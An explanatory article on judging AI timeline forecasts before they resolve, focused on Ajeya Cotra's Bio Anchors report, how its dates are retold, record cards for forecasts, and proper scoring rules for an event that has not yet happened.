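# Judging long-range AI timeline forecasts before they resolve

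## The 2020–2021 reports and the dates they gave

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Older forecasts tended to name a decade. In the 1990s, Ray Kurzweil and others estimated the computing power of the human brain, looked at how fast computers were getting cheaper, and concluded that human-level AI would arrive between 2010 and 2030. In 2020 and 2021, researchers at Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, published a group of longer and more cautious studies. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, usually shortened to Bio Anchors. It gives an arrival distribution, which is the probability, for each year, that transformative AI will have arrived by then.

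The forecast event is transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), Cotra tied this to economic growth, saying TAI would make the world economy double every two and a half years, compared with about every 25 years now. She did not specify what the AI looks like, whether it is one program or many, or whether it has feelings.

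### Why a foundation wanted a date

Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander put its funds at $20 billion and guessed that it supplied most of the money in AI safety. Its AI programme mostly funds work to prevent catastrophes, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025). The foundation began that work on a hunch about when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive. In 2016, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that TAI had a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

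Cotra wanted to test whether a detailed model would support this. She told Filan that the most important question was whether anyone could argue convincingly for a probability in the tens of percent that TAI would arrive within 10 to 20 years. If so, the foundation would spend more on AI relative to other causes, and would direct the money at particular institutions and the kinds of system they were likely to build. If TAI seemed implausible within 30 years, the foundation would favour slower work, such as programmes for high-school students, because the people who would build TAI might still be children or not yet born.

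The foundation cared most about the early end of the curve, but Cotra said she was most confident in the median, the year by which the probability reaches 50%. Anyone evaluating her report has to decide whether to judge it by the early end or the median.

### Six reports, two arrival distributions

Six reports from these two years are usually discussed together. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* lists most of them, along with the question each one addresses.

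| Report | Published | Question | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Roodman, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* | 2020 | What does the long history of world output imply about future growth? | Central projection runs off to infinity in the 2040s; no date for AI |
| Joe Carlsmith, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* | 2020 | How powerful a computer would do what a brain does? | Probably 10^13 to 10^17 arithmetic operations per second |
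| Ajeya Cotra, Bio Anchors | September 2020 | When could someone afford to train a transformative model? | 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052, almost 80% by 2100 |
| Tom Davidson, *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* | March 2021 | What would the record of other research efforts lead one to expect? | 8% by 2036, just under 20% by 2100 |
| Tom Davidson, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* | June 2021 | Could AI that replaces most workers speed up growth dramatically? | Plausible by 2100 that growth is ten times today's 2% a year |
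| Joe Carlsmith, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* | 2021 | How likely is a catastrophe from AI systems that seek power? | About 5% by 2070 |

Only Cotra's Bio Anchors and Davidson's semi-informative priors report give a probability distribution for when advanced AI will arrive, and the two are far apart. Cotra and Davidson were colleagues at the same foundation. Davidson deliberately set aside what AI systems can do. He treated advanced AI as one more ambitious research goal and asked how often such goals succeed for a given amount of effort. His probabilities, as interpreted in *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* (2022), are 8% by 2036 and 18% by 2100, compared with Cotra's 18% and 80%.

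Open Philanthropy disclaims any institutional view on AI, so there is no official Open Philanthropy forecast. When Cotra (2020) posted *Draft report on AI timelines* on 18 September 2020, she said her conclusions did not represent an institutional view. She also warned that her quantitative estimates were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the report's key graphics on social media.

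### How Bio Anchors gets from brains to a year

Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train one model that would be transformative once copies of it were working throughout the economy, and when somebody could pay for that. She took this approach because nobody knows how to predict directly when AI will be powerful enough. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training a model means running it on many examples and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters. The FLOP this takes are the model's training compute. TAI might well come some other way, for instance from many specialised systems working together, but Cotra used a single large model as a proxy because she could put a price on it.

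Cotra began with the brain, which has about 10^15 synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), each firing roughly once a second. Carlsmith's report counts a firing as something like one FLOP, which puts the brain at around 10^15 FLOP per second, give or take a factor of a hundred. Cotra adjusted this figure up because what people build tends to be less efficient than what evolution produced (cameras still lag behind eyes), and down because a transformative model need not do everything a person does. The net adjustment was a factor of ten upward, so the model would need about 10^16 FLOP for each second it runs.

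Training such a model takes far more computation than running it, and how much more depends on the amount of experience it needs. Cotra introduced the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long a model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while a program that plays StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it gets feedback that it has lost. If a model could learn to do science only by carrying out whole research projects, each round of feedback might take months. Nobody had studied which case applies to TAI, so Cotra kept a short, a medium and a long version, and added three other biological comparisons. She called all six "anchors".

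| Anchor | Assumption | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about what a brain computes between birth and age 32, with an allowance for worse design | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
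| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation that animals have done since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

The FLOP figures come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, and the weights come from Astral Codex Ten. The two accounts differ on the weights for the short and long horizons, which Epoch AI gives as 15% and 20%.

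Some of the estimates are cruder than they look. For evolution, Cotra multiplied about 10^16 seconds by 10^20 animals alive at a time and 10^5 FLOP per second per animal, which treats every animal as a nematode worm. Nobody could defend the result, about 10^41 FLOP, to within a factor of ten. It serves as a very high estimate of how much computation training might require, just as the lifetime anchor serves as a very low one.

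Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the most "subjective and fraught" part of the exercise. She gave less weight to the lifetime anchor partly because of a rough market argument that if a million dollars were enough to train a transformative model, somebody would have done it already. People who expected TAI within five years objected that markets are not that efficient and that she was ruling out their view in advance. She partly conceded the point. When she weighted all the anchors equally, the median hardly changed, but the probabilities for the first five and ten years did.

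If training requires 10^33 FLOP, it would have cost 10^16 dollars (ten quadrillion) in 2020, when a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, and nobody could have paid that. Suppose, roughly as Cotra did, that the price of a FLOP halves every two and a half years and that better algorithms halve the number of FLOP needed at the same pace. By 2040 each has halved eight times, a factor of 256, and the cost has fallen to 10^16 / (256 × 256) dollars, or about $150 billion. Cotra's projected spending on the largest training run, $1 billion in 2025 and doubling every two years, reaches that sum at about the same time, so this requirement gives a date of 2040.

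The example also shows why researchers distinguish training compute from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. At 2040 prices, $150 billion buys about 4 × 10^30 FLOP, far short of 10^33. But each FLOP would accomplish as much as 256 did with the algorithms of 2020, so the run's effective compute reaches 10^33.

The same calculation gives about 2037 for the short-horizon estimate of 10^32 FLOP and the mid-2050s for the long-horizon estimate of 10^37 FLOP. The second date is a lower bound because Cotra capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's output and assumed that progress in chips and algorithms would eventually level off.

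She treated each anchor as a spread of possible values and not as a point. For any year Y, the forecast is a weighted sum:

P(Y) = w₁ · P(R₁ ≤ A(Y)) + … + w₆ · P(R₆ ≤ A(Y))

Here A(Y) is the effective compute that the largest budget can buy in year Y, R is the compute required under a given anchor, and w is that anchor's weight. The probability rises each year because A(Y) grows and exceeds more of the possible requirements.

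The curve estimates when a training run for TAI would become affordable. TAI could come later if developers lacked the data or training environments to use the compute, and earlier if someone found a cheaper way to build it. Karnofsky reports in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that Cotra thought the model was probably too aggressive for the next few years, probably too conservative more than 50 years out, and most useful in between.

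### How much the median leaves out

The report's combined forecast gives a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to Epoch AI's tabulation. The probability reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. Most people who have heard of the report remember only the 2052 date.

Cotra's forecast spreads its probability over a long period, with the middle 80% running from 2031 to some time after 2100. It puts about 18% of the probability before the end of 2036, another 32% between then and 2052, 28% between 2052 and 2100, and the last 22% on later dates or never. Near the median, 2052, the cumulative probability rises by roughly one and a half percentage points a year. The forecast therefore gives 2052 itself only a one or two percent chance, so it would be a serious mistake to read 2052 as her prediction of the year.

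Quoted only by its median, 2052, Cotra's forecast looks identical to that of someone nearly certain that TAI will come within five years of that date. If TAI arrived in 2035, the second forecaster would have been plainly wrong, while Cotra's result would be mediocre, because she had given more than 10% to an arrival by then.

The chance of TAI in the early years can change a good deal while the median barely moves, so someone who follows only the median will miss disagreements that matter to a funder worried about the next decade. Cotra told Filan that raising the assumed starting budget from $1 billion to $100 billion would lift the chance of TAI within five years from 3% to 10%. The later years would change much less, because spending reaches the same ceiling either way. Astral Codex Ten describes a broader test, in which Alexander changed the weights in Cotra's spreadsheet, cut the spending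 ceiling to a tenth, and assumed lower economic growth, a slower fall in chip prices and faster algorithmic progress. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065.

Cotra was also unsure of the curve itself. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* lists the ranges she thought defensible, which were a 2% to 45% chance by 2036, a 60% to 90% chance by 2100, and a median between 2040 and 2090. She told Filan that her own beliefs were somewhat more spread out than the model's output. Karnofsky insisted on his blog, Cold Takes, that Bio Anchors does not pinpoint the most likely year.

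### Judging a forecast of one event

As of October 2026, TAI has not arrived and Cotra's median is 26 years away, but people have already judged the forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander credits the report with foreseeing the AI boom and with getting right most of the assumptions that its critics attacked, but he thinks a date centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible".

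It is hard to say what would make a verdict like that correct. A weather forecaster can be checked by collecting all the days on which she gave a 30% chance of rain and counting how many were wet. TAI can arrive for the first time only once, so a forecast of its arrival can't be checked this way. The forecast gave some probability to almost every year of the century, so arrival in 2034 or 2071 would be consistent with it but would not confirm it. Grant-makers and governments also have to decide before TAI arrives how much to trust the 10%, the 50% and the 80%, and the only evidence they have is what has happened since 2020.

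## Writing down exactly which forecast is being judged

Two careful readers can agree about everything that has happened in AI and still judge Cotra's median differently because they have different events in mind. Scott Alexander found "an AGI timeline centered around the 2050s" implausible (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2026). He was thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do any mental work a person can. A commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Contradict My Take on OpenPhil's Past AI Beliefs* (2025) thought a median of about 2050 was still reasonable and gave 2045 as their own, but they were thinking of the event Cotra defined, in which AI makes the world economy grow ten times faster.

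Before scoring a forecast, a judge has to write down which event it gives a date for, who made it and when, and which conditions apply.

### The event

Taken literally, Cotra's model gives the year when the computation needed to train a transformative model becomes "attainable for an AI development project" (Epoch AI, *Grokking Bioanchors*).

The definition of TAI also varies slightly. Cotra's has the economy doubling every two and a half years, which is growth of 32% a year. Davidson, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, interpreted this as 20–30% a year, and at 20% the economy takes almost four years to double. The difference doesn't affect Cotra's dates, because her calculation doesn't use the growth rate. It would matter if growth settled at 22% and someone had to decide whether TAI had arrived.

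The forecast changes more when people retell it. On Coefficient Giving's website, Davidson put Cotra's 80% by 2100 next to his own 20% under the label "human-level AI", and noted that the definitions differed slightly. Alexander used the same label in Astral Codex Ten in 2022, and Yudkowsky summarised Cotra's report as giving a median for AGI.

A swap like that can move even a single forecaster's median by decades. After the draft came out, Cotra gave 2055 as her median for TAI. When readers asked why Metaculus, a forecasting website, had a median of 2035 for "fully general AI", she answered that 2035 was reasonable for that event and that her own guess might be even earlier. The Metaculus question required a program that could pass a Turing test, score in the top quarter on a school mathematics exam and explore an old Atari game. A program could do all of that without speeding up economic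 growth tenfold.

Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers for a paper published in 2017. Asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the researchers gave a median of about 2061. A random subset was asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their median was about 2138. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job soon afterwards, so most of that 77-year gap comes from the wording. Karnofsky concluded that the respondents hadn't thought very hard.

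Even the term "transformative AI" no longer refers to a single event. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* uses it for AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the pace of technological progress. The philosopher Toby Ord gave Robert Wiblin a median of 2038 for transformative AI, which he defined partly by its ability to take over the world. Comparing Ord's 2038 with Cotra's 2052 therefore means comparing forecasts of different events as well as different forecasters.

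Human extinction is even further removed from TAI. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post wanted to compare Cotra with Yudkowsky, whose dated statements were about AI killing everyone. The commenter guessed that her 2050 would become about 2056 for an AI able to kill all humans and run the economy without them. That guess dates an ability, and adding a lag can't turn it into a date for extinction, which may never happen. Someone who thinks TAI has a 10% chance of killing everyone has no median date for extinction, because their cumulative probability never exceeds 10%.

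### Translating one event into another

Where one event does lead to the other, a judge can translate by stating a lag and how uncertain it is. If F(Y) is the probability that compute has become affordable by year Y, and the lag is L years with probability p(L), then

P(TAI by Y) = sum over L of p(L) × F(Y − L)

Suppose TAI arrives as soon as the compute for it is affordable with probability 1/4, five years later with probability 1/2, and ten years later with probability 1/4. The model gives an 18% probability that the compute is affordable by 2036, 10% by 2031 and, interpolating between its published points, about 4% by 2026. The probability of TAI by 2036 is then 18/4 + 10/2 + 4/4, or 10.5%. The median arrival date moves from 2052 to 2057 or 2058.

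An average lag of five years moves the median five or six years later, which is a small change in a forecast that runs past 2100. But it removes more than 40% of the probability the forecast gives to years before 2037.

The length of the lag is debatable. Filan asked Cotra whether a training run might take decades once somebody could pay for it. She thought probably not, because developers can process much of the data in parallel. With 100 million examples taken 100,000 at a time, only 1,000 steps have to happen one after another. She was less sure about the evolution anchor and the longest horizons, where the delay might stretch the late end of the curve. An economy also needs time to put a new system to work.

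The lag can also be negative if, as Karnofsky expects, a combination of narrower systems produces TAI without one giant training run. Epoch AI suggests that the single-model route could serve as a soft upper bound on the date. If TAI has a 50% chance of arriving when the compute becomes affordable, a 25% chance of arriving five years earlier and a 25% chance of arriving five years later, the probability by 2036 is just under 19%, almost what the model gives with no adjustment for lag. A judge who uses Cotra's curve directly as a TAI forecast is therefore assuming that the errors roughly cancel, which is defensible but should be stated.

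### The model, the author and the foundation

Several sets of numbers circulate as "the Bio Anchors forecast".

| Source of the numbers | By 2036 | Median | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | 18% | 2052 | 78% |
| Cotra's bottom line in 2020 | about 15% | about 2050 | |
| Cotra in an interview after the draft | 12–15% | 2055 | 70–80% |
| Karnofsky's summary of Bio Anchors | more than 10% | about 2055 | about 80% |
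| Karnofsky's own view in 2021 | at least 10% | 2060 | about 67% |

Cotra's 2020 bottom line comes from her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), and Karnofsky's summary comes from Cold Takes' *Where AI Forecasting Stands Today*. Her lower figures for 2036 fit her opinion that the model's near-term probabilities were too high. If TAI arrived in 2035, a judge who used 18% would credit her with 1.5 times the probability that a judge who used 12% would. If TAI didn't arrive by 2036, the choice would make little difference, since she would have given that outcome either 82% or 88%.

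The model's curve is also narrower than what Cotra believed. The model's compute requirement alone spans about 22 orders of magnitude, and she told Filan that her doubt about whether the model was right added a considerable but smaller amount of uncertainty. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that she entered several of the inputs as single guesses with no spread. Including uncertainty about those inputs would make the final distribution much wider, and the commenter was not sure that the model should then narrow anyone's uncertainty by much. The judge can score either the model or Cotra, but should not take the median from one and the spread from the other.

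Karnofsky's view needs its own entry. In *"Biological Anchors" Is About Bounding, Not Pinpointing, AI Timelines* (2021), he gave three probabilities, each with a range of other estimates he could sympathise with. The last column gives Davidson's semi-informative priors estimates for comparison.

| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found reasonable | Davidson's report |
|---|---|---|---|
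| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% | 8% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% | 13% |
| 2100 | about two in three | one in three to 90% | 20% |

Karnofsky based his 2060 forecast on how surprised he would be if TAI hadn't arrived by then. He would be "mildly surprised", which on most subjects he would translate as 60–65%, but he lowered the number to 50% because he thought people who expect TAI carry a burden of proof. He chose 2060 because he thought that by then developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take huge amounts of computation to attempt even once, and would have had 40 years to solve everything else. He considered training runs as large as the evolution anchor's only for 2100. In an email that Tyler Cowen printed in Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he held to the floor for the century, saying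 he did not see how anyone got below about one in three.

Davidson's estimates fall below Karnofsky's range at every date, but they are the output of a method and need not be his opinion.

The ranges are awkward to score. "At least 10%" is a floor, so if TAI came in 2035, a judge could credit Karnofsky with any probability from 10% upward. The 10% to 50% range describes which other people's estimates he could understand, not how unsure he was. The fair entry is 10%, marked as a floor.

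Karnofsky returned to these numbers in December 2025, in a comment under Yudkowsky's post. He said the 2021 article was probably the best public account of what he had believed in November 2021 and for several years before. He had since moved to more than 50% by 2036, and even by about 2031, a view he would have struggled to understand in 2021. He accepted that his old numbers might count as bad timelines, depending on how foreseeable the change was. In his defence, he said that very few people had made comparably specific forecasts that contradicted his and now looked more correct, though he credited Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster with much shorter timelines, with being closer in one exchange. Whether the change was foreseeable depends on the evidence available in 2021, so his new probability doesn't settle it.

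Attributing a forecast to the foundation is harder. Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that Cotra's report represented the foundation's view. A commenter with some inside knowledge agreed that a median of about 30 years was a fair summary for 2020. Another replied that staff disagreed too much to speak coherently of what Open Philanthropy believed, and that most of its AI safety money went to scenarios with timelines shorter than 30 years. Both can be right, because a foundation can spend heavily on an outcome it thinks has a 15% chance. Karnofsky said that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 was more than enough to justify urgent action, and that he had spent much of 2016 to 2022 asking what to fund if only ten, five or three years remained.

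Grants can show which scenarios a funder took seriously, but not a probability that anyone could score. The entry for Open Philanthropy should therefore stay blank, and whether its grants were wise is a separate question.

### Pauses and regulation

Cotra's model leaves out outside events that might halt AI research, so its forecast is conditional on nothing stopping the work. According to Epoch AI, she listed unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation among her reasons for thinking the model's near-term probabilities were too high. Her own probabilities were, in her words, close to "all-things-considered", so they should take regulation into account.

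If governments or companies halt AI development, a judge could void the forecast from that day. Alternatively, the judge could count the delay against the forecaster, on the grounds that the forecast should have allowed for it, or extend the deadline by the length of the halt.

The same forecast can look mediocre or very good depending on an unwritten rule about how to treat a halt in AI development. Suppose a worldwide halt lasts from 2030 to 2050 and there is no TAI by the end of 2052. If the halted years count, Cotra's model gave that outcome a 50% probability. If they don't count, only the model's probability of TAI by 2032 applies, so the probability of no TAI is about 88%. If the halt voids the forecast, scoring ends in 2030 and the figure is 92%.

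The pauses of 2026 were far smaller. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. At this stage the model's cumulative probability rises by about one percentage point a year, so two weeks account for about 0.04 of a point. The model also estimates when any one project could obtain the compute, and a pause at one company doesn't stop the others. These pauses shouldn't change the card, though a long halt across all the leading developers would.

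Voiding forecasts when AI development is halted introduces a bias. Governments and companies are most likely to call a halt when AI is advancing fast, so the remaining cases are mostly slow ones, which favors anyone who forecast a late date. Extending the deadline instead favors early forecasts, since a forecaster whose date has passed can always blame the delay. It also overcorrects, because chips may keep getting cheaper while a ban on large training runs is in force. At Cotra's rate, a dollar would buy four times as much compute after five years.

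A ban could also leave the compute affordable but forbid anyone to use it. The event the model literally dates would then have happened without TAI being developed.

The simplest fair treatment is to leave the model's curve conditional and Cotra's own view unconditional and, if a general halt lasts a year or more, to report the result both with and without the halted years. The judge has to apply whatever rule they pick to every forecaster in the comparison.

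### The date of record

Cotra did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020, finishing a month after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. She posted the draft on 18 September 2020. In her notice, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that she had not fully incorporated the feedback she had received since July and that the draft might well contain errors.

The years without TAI count from September 2020, when other people could first rely on the numbers. Whether her assumptions were reasonable depends on what she could have known in July 2020.

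The report can still be judged as a forecast even though it was labeled a draft. Epoch AI still described it as one in 2022, by which time people working on AI governance had already used its results. But the label makes it easy to judge the wrong version. Cotra published the model as code that anyone could alter, and Guille Costa, an intern at Open Philanthropy, released a variant in which a scaled-up GPT-3 might be enough for TAI. With Cotra's other assumptions unchanged, this variant implied a median of 2040, so a judge who sees that date attributed to Bio Anchors is looking at Costa's version.

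Cotra moved her forecast to earlier dates in 2022. Each version needs its own card, because judging only the revision would ignore any error in the original, and judging only the original would give her no credit for correcting it.

### A record card for Bio Anchors

| Entry | Bio Anchors, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Forecaster | Ajeya Cotra; no forecast on record for Open Philanthropy |
| Date of record | 18 September 2020, on evidence up to about July 2020 |
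| Event the model dates | First year in which one AI project could obtain the compute to train a transformative model |
| Event people care about | TAI: AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster, doubling roughly every two and a half years |
| Lag between the two | None assumed, with errors possible in both directions; a judge who adds a lag writes its length and spread here |
| Model's probabilities | 8% by 2030, 10% by 2031, 18% by 2036, 47% by 2050, 50% by 2052, 78% by 2100 |
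| After 2100 or never | About 22% |
| Author's own view | About 15% by 2036, median about 2050, somewhat wider spread than the model |
| Conditions | Model: no outside event halts AI research. Author's own view: none |
| Rule for halts | Ignore pauses by single developers and general halts of less than a year; for longer general halts, report the result with and without the halted years |
| Sign of arrival | Measured growth in world output of at least 20% a year, the low end of Davidson's reading, with AI as the main cause; official figures will lag the event |
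| Other versions | Costa's variant (median 2040) and Cotra's 2022 revision each need a separate card |

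## Scoring the years that have passed without the event

A judge who has filled in the record card still needs a rule for turning the probabilities and the passing years into a score. Some obvious rules reward forecasters for stating probabilities they don't believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule proper if forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probabilities they actually hold, and strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score.

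Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that a bridge will open late. A simple way to score her forecast is to measure the gap between the probability she states and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the bridge opens late and 0 if it opens on time. If she says 30%, she expects a gap of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If she says 0%, she expects a gap of 0.30, so she can expect a better score by hiding her doubts.

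The Brier score squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Saying 30% now gives her an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, compared with 0.30 for saying 0%. The log score is the natural logarithm (ln) of the probability she gave to what happened, so it is zero if she was certain and right, and negative otherwise. If she says 30%, her expected log score is 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.7 × ln 0.7 = −0.61.

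| She says | Expected gap | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | minus infinity |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |

A lower gap or Brier score is better, as is a log score closer to zero. Only the last two columns have their best values at 30%, which is what she believes.

The Brier and log scores differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad log score. Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018) object in *Countdown Regression* that this penalty pushes forecasters towards distributions too wide to be useful. The objection matters for Bio Anchors, which has a very wide distribution.

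### A log score for a date that hasn't come

Suppose the judge looks at the end of year t. TAI has arrived in 2021, or in 2022, and so on up to year t, or it hasn't arrived yet. An arrival distribution gives each of these outcomes a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The judge can therefore use the ordinary log score, where F(Y) is the probability of arrival by the end of year Y:

- if TAI arrived in year Y, the score is ln(F(Y) − F(Y − 1))
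- if TAI hasn't arrived by the end of year t, the score is ln(1 − F(t))

A forecaster who gave the event a 20% chance of happening by today has a score so far of ln 0.8, or −0.22. The score gets worse each year as F(t) rises, until the event happens and the first formula applies.

Medical statisticians have the same problem when a study ends and some patients are still alive. They know only that these patients will die after the closing date, so they call the records censored. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves that the censored log score is proper if the time when observation stops reveals nothing about when the event would have happened. Voiding a forecast when governments halt AI development would break that assumption, because halts don't happen at random.

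With a fixed judging date, the score is proper but not strictly proper, because two forecasts that assign the same probabilities to every year up to today get the same score, even if one predicts TAI next year and the other predicts it in 2090.

*When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) shows that the censored log score can fail if the event may never happen and observation may never end, because some outcomes then get no score. This is relevant to Bio Anchors, which puts 22% probability on arrival after 2100 or never. A judge can avoid the problem by naming a date and scoring "not yet" on that date, since every outcome then has a score.

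*Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) covers forecasts that assign probabilities to blocks of time, such as whole years. If such a forecast is scored in October, part of that year's probability belongs to the months still to come, and the right way to divide it depends on the true distribution, which nobody knows. Yanagisawa recommends using many narrow blocks, more than 16 in the experiments. Scoring yearly forecasts only on 31 December also solves the problem, because no year has to be divided.

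### The Brier score and the ranked probability score

Once a deadline has passed, an arrival distribution can be scored as a yes-or-no forecast for that deadline. The Brier score is a proper test of F(D), the forecast probability that TAI arrives by the end of year D. If TAI hasn't arrived by then, the score is F(D)².

For a deadline still in the future, Yanagisawa derives a Brier score that mixes the penalties for "yes" and "no". The weight on "yes" has to equal the true probability that the event will happen between now and the deadline. Forecasters disagree about that probability, so a judge can't use the formula to decide between them. Of the four scores that Yanagisawa extends to censored data, only a simple version of the log score avoids such an unknown weight.

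Graf and colleagues (1999), in *Assessment and comparison of prognostic classification schemes for survival data*, adapted the Brier score to studies in which some patients drop out before the deadline. Their version gives more weight to the patients who remain, to make up for those who left. Rindt and colleagues show that this can go wrong if a patient's characteristics affect when they drop out. In their example, a false distribution gets a better (lower) score than the true one, 0.204 against 0.220. A judge who has watched for TAI without interruption has no dropouts to correct for, so the score is just F(D)², the square of the probability the forecast gave to TAI arriving by the deadline D.

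The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for every possible deadline:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − H(z))² dz, where H(z) is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is measured in years. A forecaster who names a single date with certainty is penalized by the number of years they missed by, and one who spreads probability over a range of dates gets a smaller penalty for a near miss than for a far one. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) lists the CRPS as strictly proper, which holds when the date of the event is known.

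Avati and colleagues extended the CRPS to censored dates by adding up F(z)² only as far as today. Rindt and colleagues proved that this score isn't proper, contrary to Avati and colleagues' claim. Suppose a forecaster privately agrees with Bio Anchors and knows that the judge will score her at the end of 2026. If TAI hasn't arrived by then, she is penalized only for the probability she gave to the years before 2027, so where she puts the rest doesn't affect her score. If TAI has arrived, she is also penalized for every later year in which she still thought it might not have come, which adds about 22 points even if the judge stops counting at 2100. She can avoid those points by claiming that TAI is certain to arrive on 1 January 2027, and she gets no penalty for this claim if TAI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026.

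A judge who used this rule for AI timelines would reward every forecaster for predicting the event next January. In a simulation by Rindt and colleagues, the rule gave a false distribution a score of 1.65 and the true one 3.88, where lower is better. The censored log score ranked them correctly.

### Bio Anchors against a rival with a 2030 median

To compare two forecasts, a judge needs a complete probability curve for each. For Bio Anchors, the example below uses the model's probabilities from the record card and Cotra's 3% for the first five years. The curve starts at zero at the end of 2020, reaches 3% at the end of 2025, and joins the points with straight lines, which gives 4% by the end of 2026.

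The rival forecast is invented. It dates the same event from the same starting point and gives 50% by the end of 2030. It assumes that the chance of TAI arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already, is constant, which works out at 6.7%. The probability of arrival within n years is then 1 − 2^(−n/10), or 34% by the end of 2026. The closest real forecast is Yudkowsky's. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, "albeit not totally seriously".

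If the rest of 2026 passes without TAI, the scores will be:

| Score at the end of 2026 | Bio Anchors | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of no TAI so far | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Censored log score (nearer zero is better) | −0.041 | −0.416 |
| Brier score for the 2026 deadline (lower is better) | 0.0016 | 0.116 |
| Censored CRPS (lower is better, but not proper) | 0.003 | 0.256 |

Bio Anchors scores better on every line. Six years without TAI had a probability of 0.96 under Bio Anchors and 0.66 under the rival, so the likelihood ratio is 1.46, meaning that this outcome was 1.46 times as probable under Bio Anchors. The difference between the log scores, 0.375, gives the same ratio, since e^0.375 is 1.46.

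The years without the event only weakly favor Bio Anchors over the rival forecast. Someone who thought in 2020 that the two were equally credible should now give Bio Anchors 59% and the rival 41%. The rival's Brier penalty is 72 times as large, but this exaggerates the lead because a ratio of Brier scores doesn't measure strength of evidence.

### If TAI arrives in 2030, 2037 or 2050

Once TAI arrives, the judge replaces the probability of "not yet" with the probability each forecaster gave to the year of arrival. The judge can also use the CRPS, because the date is now known. The CRPS values in the table are calculated as if TAI arrived at the end of that year, and they ignore everything after 2100.

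| TAI arrives in | Log score, Bio Anchors | Log score, rival | Who gave that year more probability | CRPS, Bio Anchors | CRPS, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | −4.61 | −3.33 | Rival, 3.6 times as much | 18.1 | 2.8 |
| 2037 | −3.88 | −3.81 | Rival, 1.07 times as much | 13.0 | 4.2 |
| 2050 | −3.88 | −4.71 | Bio Anchors, 2.3 times as much | 8.8 | 12.0 |

The ranking under the log score flips in 2038, when Bio Anchors gives the year 2.07% and the rival gives it 2.06%. The margin is so small that rounding in the published figures could move the flip by a year. If Bio Anchors had given 46% by 2050 instead of 47%, the flip would come in 2039. The rival also leads again for an arrival between 2053 and 2056, because the straight lines cut Bio Anchors' yearly probability from 1.5% to 0.6% as soon as 2052 ends. A smooth curve would decline more gradually.

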